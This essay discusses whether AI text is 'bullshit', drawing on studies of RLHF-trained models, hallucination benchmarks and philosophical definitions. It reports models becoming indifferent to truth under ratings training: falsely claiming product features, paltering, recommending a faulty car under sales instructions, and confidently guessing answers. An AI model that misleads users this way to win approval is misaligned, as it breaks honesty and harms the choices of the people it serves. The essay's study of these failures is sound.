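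"Machine Bullshit" compares two small open models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback in which ratings reflected the customer's immediate satisfaction. Before this training, Llama-3-8b claimed that the cheapest product had the feature 20.9% of the time when it had no information either way, and 11.8% of the time when the product lacked it. After training, it did so 84.5% and 67.9% of the time. The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285, more than a quarter of its range, while the share of responses that received the top rating rose to over 80%.

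The study also measures truth-tracking more directly with Cramér's V, which shows how closely two sets of categories are associated, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Between the information Llama-3-8b had and what it claimed, V fell from 0.575 to 0.269. This comparison doesn't require estimating the model's beliefs. The researchers add that the model had mostly stopped reporting the information it had, rather than becoming much more confused about the products.

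*The Polite Liar* argues that this is to be expected from training on human ratings. Raters tend to choose a full and confident answer over one that admits ignorance. A second model learns to predict their choices, and training then pushes the chatbot towards answers that this model scores highly, which rewards the chatbot for appearing to know. In one of the paper's examples, from October 2024, a user asks a chatbot for the time in Tokyo, and it replies that it is 3:47 PM. When the user objects that the chatbot has no access to the time, it apologises and agrees.

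This argument is compatible with the proof by Kalai and colleagues that pre-training alone produces errors. Pre-training explains why a model lacks the right answer about an obscure birthday, and rewards for confidence help explain why it gives a date anyway.

*The Polite Liar* goes too far in saying that "truth carries no gradient" in the resulting reward landscape, meaning that being right does not in itself raise the reward. Even after training, Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had the feature more often when it did (97.8%) than when it didn't (67.9%). And the Marketplace customers could see only prices when they talked to the assistant, so they couldn't penalize its errors. Developers can also reward a model for admitting ignorance, as *The Polite Liar* recommends, although the paper notes that users find such models less helpful.

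### Paltering and other kinds of bullshit

The Princeton and Berkeley researchers also looked for specific kinds of bullshit in models' writing. Empty rhetoric is flowery language that adds nothing, such as praise for a red car's "style, charm, and adventure". Weasel words are vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement, and unverified claims assert something without evidence. Paltering is misleading people with true statements, as when an adviser reports a fund's strong past returns but leaves out its high risks.

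In one Marketplace conversation, a customer wanted the cheapest vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps fine dust. Two of the three models had one, and the assistant had no information about the filter on the cheapest. Before the training on ratings, Llama-3-8b named the two that had the filter and gave the lower of their prices. Afterwards it recommended the cheapest of the three as one that "may meet your requirement" and said it was popular and easy to empty. It didn't mention which models were known to have the filter.

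All four kinds became more common in Marketplace after training. Paltering rose by 57.8%, unverified claims by 55.6%, empty rhetoric by 39.8% and weasel words by 26.8%. After training, paltering also harmed customers' choices the most, and its estimated effect was nearly twice as large as before. The increases were much smaller elsewhere, ranging from about 8% to 10% on BullshitEval, a set of 2,400 scenarios that the researchers wrote for 100 assistant roles, and from about 4% to 10% on a set of political questions. The training seems to have had its strongest effect in the kind of situation where bullshit was rewarded.

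Instructions, like training, affect how far a model disregards truth. When the researchers told models to serve both the user and an institution with its own interests, unverified claims rose by about 26% in both GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The assistant in BullshitEval often plays a salesman. Told to sell a used car with engine misfires, GPT-4o-mini mentioned the misfires but still recommended the car to "anyone in need of a reliable ride". Some of the indifference to truth in these cases should be attributed to whoever wrote the instructions.

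The four kinds are probably not all signs of indifference. Someone who palters has to know which truths to leave out, so the adviser who hides a fund's risks is paying close attention to the facts. He is more like a liar than like the man who said yes about the Sunday ferry. A model that palters may also depend heavily on its information.

The researchers' instructions for spotting weasel words list "might" and "could" among the signs, but honest speakers also use these words when they are unsure. *The Polite Liar* argues that models should hedge more when they are uncertain, and a model that did so could do worse on the weasel-word count.

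People also disagree about which texts contain these faults. The researchers compared the verdicts of their judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, with those of 1,200 people. Agreement among the people was between 0.03 and 0.18, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model matched the majority's verdict in 70% to 90% of cases, and in every case where at least 80% of the people agreed. It can therefore recognise flagrant examples, but people may not have a settled verdict on the rest.

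### What the index misses

Assistant B's score of 1 suggests that it answered at random, but selective lying could produce the same score. If its owner ran a hotel in the fourth town and had a grudge against the second, B could have lied about those two and told the truth about the first and third, where the owner had nothing to gain from a lie. Every answer would then have depended on what the model thought likely, yet the index would still be at its maximum. The formula identifies a consistent liar by the sign of *r*, but it can't distinguish a selective liar from a bullshitter.

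The index also fails for the simplest kind of bullshitter, an assistant that says yes to every tourist, as the man who wants to seem helpful about the ferry does. There would be no "no" answers to average, so μ₀ and the index would be undefined. The researchers could still score Llama-3-8b because it sometimes said no, but the formula works worst for the models that are closest to Frankfurt's example.

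One may also doubt that *p* is a belief. It is the probability that the model gives a particular digit when answering a test question, and the researchers acknowledge that such probabilities may not fully capture how uncertain a model is. Training on ratings might change how a model answers test questions as well as how it talks to customers. Someone who thinks that models have no beliefs can still use the index to measure how consistent a model's statements to customers are with its test answers. A large gap between the two is a reason to distrust the model, whether or not it has beliefs.

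The highest scores in the study are also the least informative. The researchers report an index of 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o in scenarios where the assistant had unfavourable information and should have disclosed it. But the information was in the models' instructions, so the models probably gave nearly all of it a high probability. When beliefs hardly vary, claims can't vary with them, so even an assistant that disclosed almost everything could score close to 1. The correlations printed beside these scores also don't fit the formula. For GPT-4o-mini the correlation is −0.48, which would make the index 0.52, though a misplaced decimal point would explain the difference.

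Finally, the formula has no value for "I don't know", which is often the best answer a model can give.

### How often models guess

The company Artificial Analysis has built a test around that answer. Declan Jackson and colleagues at the company introduced it in *AA-Omniscience* (2025) to measure both what a model can recall and whether it declines to answer when it doesn't know. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version has 3,000 questions, and each model writes its own answers. The questions cover fields such as law, health, business and software. The main score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so a wrong guess lowers a model's score.

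The company also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The rate's denominator includes only the questions that the model did not answer correctly.

Leading models differ widely on this measure. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol.

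GPT-6.2 Astra answered the second-highest share of questions correctly, behind only Claude Fable 5.2, which shows that a well-informed model can have a high rate. Astra's 59% rate does not mean that it is wrong 59% of the time. The table below gives approximate results per 100 questions, calculated from the company's published percentages and scores. Fable's figures are the newest.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or not attempted | Guessing rate |
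|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |

Fable can answer far more questions correctly than Argon, but when it can't answer correctly, it usually answers anyway. Which model is better depends on whether a wrong answer is worse for the user than no answer.

The rate measures indifference imperfectly because it counts every wrong answer as a guess. If a model repeats a common misconception it has absorbed, that is an honest mistake, and the Bullshit Index would treat it as an honest mistake. The rate also misses bullshit that happens to be true, such as the reporter's guess about the village fair.

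A low rate also doesn't show that a model knows much. A program that declined every question would have a rate of zero, and a tiny model called LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate on the company's current list, at 8%.

The result also depends on the questions and the settings. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave that model a rate of 15% in September 2026. The rate fell to 4% the next month, when Artificial Analysis replaced some of the questions. Carbon's rate is 4% at its medium reasoning setting and 11% at high. Rates from different tests are even harder to compare. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) found that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which OpenAI then changed. Artificial Analysis measured 51% that month.

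Even so, the changes over time are too large for the choice of questions to explain. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Google's fell further. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* gave that model's rate as 88% in late 2025, and less than a year later Argon's rate was 15%. Developers can evidently reduce guessing, which supports Fisher's claim that language models need not bullshit.

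A model can also mislead by its tone, which these numbers don't measure. *The Polite Liar* describes a hypothetical model that is 70% confident in each of its answers to fifty trivia questions and gets thirty-five right. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but if every reply reads "The answer is X", the reader can't tell that three in ten are wrong.

### Style as evidence

An earlier approach was to look for bullshit in the words themselves. For *Measuring Bullshit in the Language Games played by ChatGPT*, Trevisan, Giddens and colleagues (2024) collected 1,000 articles from the journal *Nature*. They then had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, write an article for each title, following the journal's instructions to authors. ChatGPT had no experiments to report, so it made up data and filled the gaps with vague scientific language.

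The researchers trained two programs to tell the two sets apart, one by how often words occurred and the other by the contexts in which they occurred. Both were 100% accurate. The researchers then tested whether the programs could also detect, in other texts, the political language that George Orwell criticised and the language of what the anthropologist David Graeber called "bullshit jobs". They cautiously concluded that their method might serve as a measure of bullshit.

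The perfect accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because the two sets differ in many ways. People wrote one set and professional editors revised it, while ChatGPT wrote the other. An early version of the word-based program relied largely on the word "fig", which appears in the real articles but not in ChatGPT's. The researchers removed such words, but the program could still tell the sets apart by any habit of ChatGPT's prose, even one unrelated to indifference to truth.

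To isolate indifference to truth, one would have to keep the writer the same. For instance, one could give ChatGPT real results for half the titles and none for the other half, then see whether a program could tell which articles were based on real results. Without such a comparison, the test might flag a careful experiment that a scientist wrote up with ChatGPT, and miss invented data that a fraud wrote up in the style of a *Nature* article.

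### From a score to a single text

For questions like those in the test, readers can use the figures in the table, but not the guessing rate, to estimate how likely an AI's answer is to be wrong. Fable gave about 91 full answers per 100 questions, and 12 of those were wrong, so its error rate was about 13% of the answers it gave. The equivalent rate was about 7% for Carbon and about 4% for Argon. These error rates differ much less than the guessing rates do, because the models in this group that guess most also know most.

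Even these percentages are averages, and a model is much less likely to be wrong about the capital of France than about a stranger's birthday. A score for the model alone also doesn't account for whether the system searched the web or had instructions to sell something, or whether a person corrected the text afterwards. If the judge doesn't know which model wrote a text, as with the Tasmanian list, they have no score to use.

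A high Bullshit Index on similar questions is a reason not to take the model's word for something, but not a reason to believe the opposite, since Assistant B may have been right about half the towns. A low index removes one reason for doubt, but a model's claim can match its estimate and still be wrong because the estimate is wrong.

Scores are more useful for judging texts in bulk. An editor with a hundred travel entries from one model could use the model's results on similar questions to estimate how many contain errors, and so how much checking to pay for. The score won't identify the entries with errors, and those for Weldborough and Hastings, for example, would presumably have had the same score.

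## Judging a text apart from the attitude of its producer

Someone who reads a travel entry closely and checks it can often find errors that can't be located from a model's score. That person is judging the text apart from its producer. If a producer's indifference to truth were enough to make a text false or worthless, checking the text would be a waste of time, because the indifference would already determine the result.

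A producer's attitude isn't enough to make a text false, since a man who only wants to seem helpful may still be right about the Sunday ferry. Whether it makes a text worthless is harder to settle, because people disagree about what makes a text worth reading. Two philosophers have tried to explain what makes a text bullshit without mentioning the producer's state of mind, and their accounts give readers features to look for in the text itself.

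### Bullshit as an activity and as a product

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen, in *Deeper into Bullshit*, finds two senses of the noun "bullshit" in the Oxford English Dictionary: "nonsense, rubbish" and "trivial or insincere talk or writing". Insincere talk is bullshit because of the speaker's state of mind, and Cohen thinks this is the kind that interested Frankfurt. Whether a text is nonsense does not depend on who produced it. Cohen had meant to refute Frankfurt with examples from academic writing, but while drafting he concluded that they were writing about different things.

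Whether a text is bullshit in Cohen's sense doesn't depend on whether its producer was bullshitting. Cohen imagines a bullshitter who tries to write nonsense but produces good sense by accident, and an honest person who reads some nonsense, believes it and repeats it. If someone who doesn't care about the truth happens to say something true, it isn't bullshit in his sense.

He is mainly interested in what he calls unclarifiable unclarity. A text has this fault if it is obscure and any clear version would no longer be recognisable as a version of the original. The obscurity may lie in a sentence, in the point of uttering it, or in how one statement supports another. This fits the way people argue about difficult authors. Hegel's admirers defend him against the charge of bullshit by showing that what he wrote makes sense, and showing that he cared about the truth wouldn't help.

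Cohen also offers a test, which he credits to Arthur J. Brown. If adding or removing a "not" leaves a statement just as plausible, the statement was unclear. Taken literally, this is too strict, because "The number of coins in this jar is even" is clear but no more plausible than its denial. Cohen's explanation of the test works better. He says that someone who would react no differently to the denial has grasped no force in the statement. A person who has bet on an even number would react differently. By this standard the Weldborough entry was clear, and its fault was that it was false. A stranger to Tasmania might find it equally easy to believe that the town has hot springs and that it doesn't, but he would pack a swimsuit only if he believed that it did.

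Cohen allows that a text can be bullshit through other faults, such as very bad arguments or speculation that nobody could settle. But he declines to define clarity, and Frankfurt objected to this in a published reply. According to Prospect, Frankfurt asked how anyone could establish that a text is unclarifiable by nature, since a text may seem obscure because it is original. This is a good reason to hesitate to call a difficult text nonsense, but it matters less for text written to fill a company's website.

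Cohen gives three reasons for criticising the product instead of the process: courtesy, strategy and evidence. Nobody needs to be courteous to a program, but the reason about evidence is stronger for AI text than for the French philosophy Cohen criticised. He could say that he knew one of the philosophers to be an honest thinker, but someone who reads a list of hot springs on a website usually doesn't know which program wrote it, what instructions it was given, or whether anybody checked the result.

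### Cova's definition

Most AI text is easy to understand, so readers need an account of bullshit that also covers clear sentences. *What's Wrong with Bullshit* (Cova, 2024) provides one. It starts from a dish on a menu that the comedian Sebastian Marx jokes about, "tasty fisherman's hodgepodge on a bed of finely crushed puree", which is fish and potatoes. Whoever named the dish cared whether the name was accurate, at least enough to call venison something else, and an experienced diner can work out what will arrive.

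Cova's other example is the CV of a student who spent two months typing answers from paper surveys into Excel for course credit. The CV describes this as responsibility for "data management, integration and integrity" at a professor's laboratory. The student chose the words carefully to avoid saying anything false. Cova regards the menu and the CV as obvious cases of bullshit, although both track the truth. Frankfurt's account therefore does not cover them, and neither do later accounts that replace indifference with carelessness.

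On Cova's definition, a claim is bullshit if it meets two conditions:

1. someone presents it as an interesting contribution to some inquiry, or it appears to be one at first sight; and
2. a minimally competent inquirer who looked more closely would find it much less interesting.

Roughly, an interesting claim gives a surprising or illuminating answer to a question that matters to us. A minimally competent inquirer understands the terms, can spot obviously bad reasoning, and knows what most people in the same community know, but needn't be a specialist. Under this requirement, a bold hypothesis that a colleague refutes after years of work was wrong but wasn't bullshit. Whether a claim is bullshit also depends on time and place, so someone who puts the earth at the centre of the solar system is talking bullshit today but wasn't in the fifteenth century.

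Looking more closely takes at least two steps. The inquirer first asks what the claim really means, and then uses easily accessible information to find out whether it is non-trivial and either true or at least reasonably supported. Cova lists five ways in which a claim can fail:

- it has no meaning;
- it has a meaning but is obviously false;
- it is true but trivial or uninteresting;
- it is true and non-trivial, but nobody could have evidence for it;
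- it is true, non-trivial and plausibly well supported, but irrelevant to the discussion.

The menu and the CV fail in the third way. This fault is fairly mild, because a reader who sees through the wording can still use the information. Someone about to order will want to know that the dish is fish and potatoes, and an employer may want someone who can enter data accurately.

Cova also argues that defining bullshit by how a speaker arrived at a claim would count far too many claims as bullshit. He imagines John, who believes what he hears in television documentaries and repeats it without checking. One documentary persuades John that homeopathy can cure cancer. In a parallel case, another persuades him that homeopathy doesn't work. John has taken the same care in both cases, but it seems right to call only the first claim bullshit. Most people learn much of what they know the way John does,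 so if his lack of inquiry were enough to make a claim bullshit, most of what they say would be bullshit.

The example is a problem for accounts based only on John, but less of one if we ask whether the whole chain behind his claim tracks the truth, since the makers of the second documentary may have consulted the medical evidence.

Whether AI bullshit must be bad depends largely on how bullshit is defined. On Frankfurt's account, a critic who knows how a model works can often call its text bullshit without reading it, but the text may still be true, interesting and relevant. On Cova's account, bullshit is disappointing by definition, but a critic has to examine the text before calling it bullshit. A critic who calls a text bullshit in Frankfurt's sense and then condemns it as bullshit in Cova's sense is using the word with two different meanings.

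### Two paragraphs about bread

Suppose someone asks a language model how to keep bread fresh, and it writes this:

Bread goes stale even in a sealed bag, because drying out isn't the main cause. As a loaf cools, its starch slowly forms crystals, which make the crumb firm. This happens faster in a fridge than on the counter, and hardly at all in a freezer. Warming a stale slice melts some of the crystals, so it softens for a while.

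A baker then asks the same model for a paragraph on the same subject for his shop's website:

> Bread is never just bread. Freshness is a conversation between time and texture, and storing a loaf well means honouring the balance of moisture and air. When you choose a method that fits your lifestyle, you unlock your bread's full potential.

The first paragraph answers a question that matters to anyone who buys bread, and part of the answer is surprising, since many people keep their loaf in the fridge. At Cova's first step, we find that the sentences mean what they seem to mean. We can carry out the second step with a cookery book, or with two slices of bread and a couple of days. The paragraph passes both steps and is as interesting as it looked, so it isn't bullshit on his definition.

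The second paragraph doesn't get past the first step. "A conversation between time and texture" can only mean that bread changes as it gets older, which everyone knows. The advice about moisture and air doesn't tell the reader whether to want more or less of either. Nothing in the paragraph is clearly false, so a fact-checker might not object to it, but it means almost nothing. Cova would call it bullshit even if the baker had written it himself with deep feeling.

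The same program wrote both paragraphs with the same attitude towards the truth, if it has one, so the difference in quality is in the texts.

However, changing "faster" to "slower" would make the first paragraph wrong. It would read just as smoothly, and it would still pass Cova's first step because its meaning would be clear. Only someone who took the second step would find the mistake. The Weldborough entry also fails the second step, while the Hastings entry passes. The people who rang the pub to ask about the springs had taken that step, unlike the drivers who made a detour.

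### Profound sentences made at random

Cova's definition depends on what a competent inquirer would find, which may be very different from what readers actually notice. Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015) tested readers with sentences that nobody had meant anything by in *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*. The sentences came from two websites that randomly arrange impressive words in grammatical order. One uses words from the wellness author Deepak Chopra's tweets. A typical sentence is "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty".

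In the first of four studies, 280 students at the University of Waterloo rated ten such sentences from 1 (not at all profound) to 5 (very profound). The average was 2.6, between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound. Just over a quarter of the students gave an average rating above 3. In the second study, 198 people recruited online gave the random sentences an average of 2.46 and gave 2.77 to real tweets by Chopra that the researchers had picked for their vagueness.

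The last two studies added sentences for comparison. In the third, with 125 participants, motivational quotations such as "A wet person does not fear the rain" averaged 3.05 for profundity. The random sentences and Chopra's tweets together averaged 2.72, and plain truths such as "Newborn babies require constant attention" averaged 1.44. In the fourth, with 242 participants, the quotations averaged 3.13 and the random sentences 2.29. People who did better on reasoning problems tended to find the random sentences less profound, with correlations between −0.21 and −0.34 across the four studies.

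The participants could therefore tell the difference on average, but not by much. The rating scale may exaggerate their gullibility, since four of its five options are degrees of profundity. The researchers also asked them to think about what each statement might mean, which suggests that it meant something. But most ratings of the plain truths were at the bottom of the scale, so participants were willing to give low ratings. They rated sentences with words like "quantum" and "infinite" as more profound than true sentences about babies, which supports Cova's view that bullshit attracts people by seeming interesting.

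These results are more about readers than about AI. The two websites shuffle words from a list, whereas a language model asked about bread rarely writes anything so empty. A reader who overrates "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" may still judge a paragraph about starch well.

Dalton (2016), in *Bullshit for you; transcendence for me*, objected that even the random sentences could be valuable. He read "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" to a friend who had studied Tibetan Buddhism for more than a decade. She found it interesting and asked who had said it. When he told her that a computer had, she went on thinking about it with pleasure. Dalton explained that "phenomena" in Buddhism are the passing thoughts and feelings that distract the mind, and that contemplating wholeness can quiet them. If a sentence leads someone to an insight, he argued, it doesn't matter whether a sage or a computer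 produced it.

In *It's still bullshit*, Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2016) replied that they had used "bullshit" in Frankfurt's technical sense, without implying a judgement of value. In that sense, a random sentence is bullshit even if somebody finds it profound. They also suggested that reflective readers may be able to find a meaning in it but realise that they supplied it themselves.

The two sides can both be right. Dalton's friend may have had a real insight, and the sentence prompted it. But she brought years of study to it, and perhaps "Phenomena quiet infinite wholeness" would have served her just as well. If so, the sentence was useful to her only as a prompt, and she learned nothing from it as a claim.

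Zen sayings are a better case for unclear text, because somebody chose them for a purpose. In *Meaning in Gibberish*, Burdge defends the kōans of Chan Buddhism, the Chinese school that became Zen in Japan. Kōans are very short stories, often about a student's question and a teacher's answer. In one, a student asks what some grand words mean, and the abbot kicks him in the face. In one collection, students ask what Buddha is. One answer is that the mind is Buddha and another is that it is not, and the collection never treats these answers as incompatible, so the sayings fail Cohen's test of adding a "not".

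Burdge argues that the teachers deliberately produced bullshit in Cohen's sense, and that it was good because it frustrated the student's trust in language and turned his attention to everyday experience, such as the pain of a kick. Cohen had anticipated such cases. To avoid counting good poetry as bullshit, his definition excludes unclear texts that are valuable because they suggest ideas. Burdge replies that Cohen can't apply this exception consistently. In 1996 a journal published a spoof article by the physicist Alan Sokal as serious work. Cohen counts the article as bullshit, yet it too taught people something about academic writing.

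Sokal's readers, though, learned from the fact that a journal had printed the article, and hardly at all from its sentences. Something similar may be true of the kōans. Cohen distinguished the unclarity of a sentence from unclarity about why someone utters it. If Burdge is right, only the kōans' sentences are unclear, because he can explain what the teachers were doing with them. His defence shows that nonsense can do good when a teacher uses it. It gives less support to nonsense that a program produces and no teacher guides, although Dalton's friend seems to have benefited from such a text.

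### Learning from an indifferent speaker

The bread paragraph was good because a reader could check it. But people also learn from speakers they don't check, which seems to require that the speaker care about the truth. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey devised an example against a similar idea, that speakers can pass on only what they know. Easwaran (2023) quotes the example in full in *Bullshit activities*.

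In Lackey's example, Mrs Smith teaches at a Catholic elementary school that requires its teachers to cover evolution and keep their own beliefs about it to themselves. She reads reliable sources and writes reliable notes. She is a devout creationist and believes none of what she wrote, but she teaches from the notes. Lackey concludes that the pupils can come to know about evolution from her.

Easwaran classes this Mrs Smith as a liar rather than a bullshitter, because she wants her pupils to believe what she tells them and thinks it is false, although they learn the truth. He then changes the story so that the school writes the notes and requires the teachers to rehearse them and present them with apparent sincerity. In this version, Mrs Smith is incurious and has never paid much attention to the notes or formed an opinion about them, but she is a skilled actor who can make any lesson convincing.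 If the notes are good and she performs them well, the pupils still gain knowledge, even though she "was bullshitting the entire time".

The pupils aren't merely lucky, because if the evidence about evolution had been different, the school would have written different notes and Mrs Smith would have performed those. The lesson tracks the truth because the people who wrote the notes did care about it. The school acts as a responsible checker, meaning a person or institution that has checked a text's claims and takes responsibility for them.

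A language model that reads out a reliable record is in much the same position as the incurious teacher, because a user can learn from it even if it doesn't care about the truth. The same is true of a model whose developers trained it on answers they had checked, as long as the question is of the kind they checked.

If a pupil asked something that the notes didn't cover, an honest teacher would say she didn't know. The incurious Mrs Smith, if she cared only about keeping up the performance, would make up an answer and deliver it as convincingly as the rest, so the pupils couldn't tell that it wasn't from the notes. Language models often do this. Easwaran's example therefore supports trusting an indifferent speaker only while she keeps to the notes.

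### Machine-checked proofs

In mathematics, people and programs can write proofs in Lean, a language so precise that a computer can check every step against the rules of logic. According to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, Leonardo de Moura developed the first version in 2013 as a Microsoft project for proving computer code correct. Mathematicians later used it on their own work, including Peter Scholze, who wanted to convince himself that one of his results was right. Nobody doubted that Scholze cared about the truth, but someone who cares about the truth can still make mistakes in a long proof.

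In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Subhash Khot's conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, finding answers even slightly better than a standard method's is extremely hard. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the release's results to an internal model. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (2026) counts 372 of these results and notes that some, including the Unique Games proof, have a Lean certificate.

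The day after the release, Aaronson also wrote that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by any human. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had been working towards a proof of the conjecture for as long as he had known her. She told him that the written version was like the work of someone "on psychedelics", with many unclear parts and a lot of name-dropping of earlier work.

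A reader who had only the written paper might reasonably, but wrongly, have suspected that it was bullshit in Cohen's sense. The conjecture is true and the proof is correct, because each step follows from the ones before it. The proof's correctness doesn't depend on whether the model cared about the truth or had any attitude at all. The case also confirms Frankfurt's warning to Cohen that a text may be sound even if it baffles its first expert readers.

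Fortune (2026) reported in July that language models tend to cover gaps in a proof with plausible filler because, unlike a human colleague, a model has no reputation to lose by being wrong. This is a serious problem for anyone who has to trust a written argument. Filler does no harm in a Lean proof, because the checker rejects it. People still have to check that the formal statement of the theorem expresses the conjecture, but that statement is far shorter than the proof.

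Lean checks only whether a proof is correct, so it accepts proofs that nobody has reason to read or that explain their results poorly. The result about unique games is valuable because specialists wanted the answer. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who rushed to publish their own milestone result while rumours of the AI proof were circulating.

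### When the reader cannot check

Most texts can't be checked the way Lean checks a proof, and most readers have little time. Someone planning a holiday won't ring every town on a list. Such readers can't judge a text entirely on its merits, so they need to know how it was produced. Pennycook and colleagues, who insist that bullshit can be true, add in their reply to Dalton that it is "generally false and hence, often problematic". Cova grants that claims made without regard for truth may be more likely to be false and treats this as incidental to the process-based accounts, but it matters to readers who have no other way to judge a text.

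A little arithmetic shows how much it matters. Suppose a share *t* of a source's claims are true. A reader checks each claim in a way that catches a share *c* of the false ones and never rejects a true one. The probability that a claim is true, given that it has passed the check, is

*t* / (*t* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *c*)).

The table compares a source that is right 95% of the time with one that is right 60% of the time.

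| Share of false claims the reader catches | Source right 95% of the time | Source right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 60% |
| Half | 97% | 75% |
| 95% | 99.7% | 97% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

A reader who checks nothing depends entirely on the choice of source. Someone who catches every error will accept only true claims from any source, but will waste more time on a worse one.

The source's attitude isn't in the formula, but it matters as evidence about *t*, though this evidence can be weak. A sincere but muddled guide may be right less often than an incurious teacher with good notes. A model's record on similar questions is better evidence than any general claim about whether it cares about the truth.

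A further objection concerns luck. A tourist who believes the man about the Sunday ferry may be right, but only by luck. Philosophers usually deny that such a belief is knowledge. The luck also matters to the tourist in practice, because if he asks the same man about the buses on Monday, he has no reason to expect another true answer.

Neither objection applies to the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Lean catches the errors in a proof's steps, so *c* is 1 for those steps, and a proof that passes isn't correct by luck. This answers both objections completely, but only for texts that someone can put into a form a program can check.

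The incurious teacher's pupils avoid them in another way. They check nothing, so their *c* is 0, but *t* is high because the school prepared the notes carefully. The pupils still depend on how the lesson was produced. The example therefore shows that a speaker's indifference needn't matter when somebody else has taken care over the content, but not that a reader can ignore the process.

Neither example applies to the readers of the reporter who guessed the attendance at the village fair. His figure was correct, but they couldn't check it and nobody had checked it for them, so they had a poor reason to believe it.

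Readers who had only the Tasmanian list had no better reason to believe in the springs at Hastings than in those at Weldborough.

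## Deciding what a text is for and whether it works

People read a list of hot springs to find out where to go, so they need it to be true. But people also use text to fill a column, get a building permit, comfort a friend or win votes, and for some of these purposes truth matters less or not at all. Defenders of AI bullshit can therefore argue that a text may serve its purpose even if nobody cared whether it was true.

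A text is effective if it achieves a stated purpose for a stated party. Before accepting the defence, we have to ask what the text is effective at and for whom. We also need to specify the alternative, because nearly every text is better than some alternatives and worse than others.

The programming website Stack Overflow ran into this problem within days of ChatGPT's release. Its users earn points for answering each other's questions, and points bring privileges such as fewer advertisements. Users posted thousands of wrong answers from ChatGPT, which looked so much like good ones that experts had to vet them before removing them. The company banned ChatGPT's answers within a week. A plausible wrong answer worked for the person who posted it if it earned them points, but it made more work for the experts and was worse than no answer for a programmer trying to fix a bug.

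The value of the Tasmanian list also depends on the alternative. It was a cheap way for a small firm to keep its website fresh if the alternative was publishing nothing, but even the firm would have been better off with a list by someone who had phoned each place first.

### Tasks that suit a bullshitter

In December 2022, Narayanan and Kapoor called ChatGPT the greatest bullshitter ever, but they also said it could be extremely useful for three kinds of task: those where the user can easily check the result, those where truth is irrelevant, and those for which the training text contains a source of truth.

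Their example of an easily checked task was debugging. They were less sure about having a model write new code, because checking it might take longer than writing it. Current systems do some of the checking themselves, but they also take on much larger jobs than in 2022, and a large program can pass every test its user thought of and still have a security hole. Whether code is easy to check now depends mostly on how good the tests are. Mathematics has gained the most from using models for work that can be checked easily, because the proof assistant Lean can check a proof that no person has yet understood.

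Fiction was their example of a task where truth is irrelevant. Models at the time couldn't keep track of enough text to write a novel, but that limit has largely gone. "Irrelevant" is a little strong, since a novelist who puts her heroine on a Sunday ferry in 1950 may want to know whether one ran. A story can also fail by being dull, and how readers rate AI fiction is a separate question from whether it is true.

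Their example of the remaining kind was translation. Many web pages exist in two languages, so a model can learn correct translations from its training text even though nobody has labelled them. This kind of task has become more common because developers now deliberately add sources of truth by training models on checked answers in mathematics and programming. The results are more useful to people who can correct them. Someone who reads both languages can fix a bad translation, but a patient who needs a leaflet translated usually can't.

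Narayanan and Kapoor advised against using ChatGPT for education or health questions and worried about it replacing web search. They pointed out that even a 10% failure rate is too high for many uses. Their warning about search is now too broad, because it doesn't account for systems that look up the right page before answering and so have a source of truth. It still applies to models that answer from memory. Claude Fable 5.2 answered the most questions correctly on the Artificial Analysis test, but it still got too many wrong for someone who is deciding how much medicine to take and can't check the answers.

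### Aims and sincerity

Narayanan and Kapoor were mainly thinking of the person who types the request. Many texts are for somebody else, and people use them to promise, warn, apologise or thank as well as to state facts. Philosophers call these speech acts, and Easwaran extends Frankfurt's idea of bullshit to all of them.

On his theory, each kind of speech act has a characteristic intention, which is roughly the aim a person normally has in performing it. It also has sincerity conditions, which are the attitudes the person should have. Someone who warns you about a dog normally wants you to be careful and believes the dog is dangerous. If he has both the aim and the belief, he is earnest. If he wants you to be careful but believes the dog is friendly, he is insincere, as a liar is. In all other cases he is bullshitting, either because he has some other aim or because he has no view about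 the dog.

| Speech act | Characteristic intention | Sincerity condition | Bullshit because the aim is different | Bullshit because the attitude is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | The hearer will believe it, trusting the speaker | The speaker believes it | The Fourth of July orator wants to seem patriotic | A party supporter tells a voter that his party will make housing cheaper, with no idea whether it will |
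| Promise | The hearer will expect the speaker to do something | The speaker intends to do it | Two old roommates meet by chance and say "let's meet up" to be polite | Someone accepts a software licence without reading it |
| Warning | People will take care | The speaker believes there is a danger | A shop puts up a sign only because the law requires it | A chess player warns his opponent about pieces without considering whether they are a threat |

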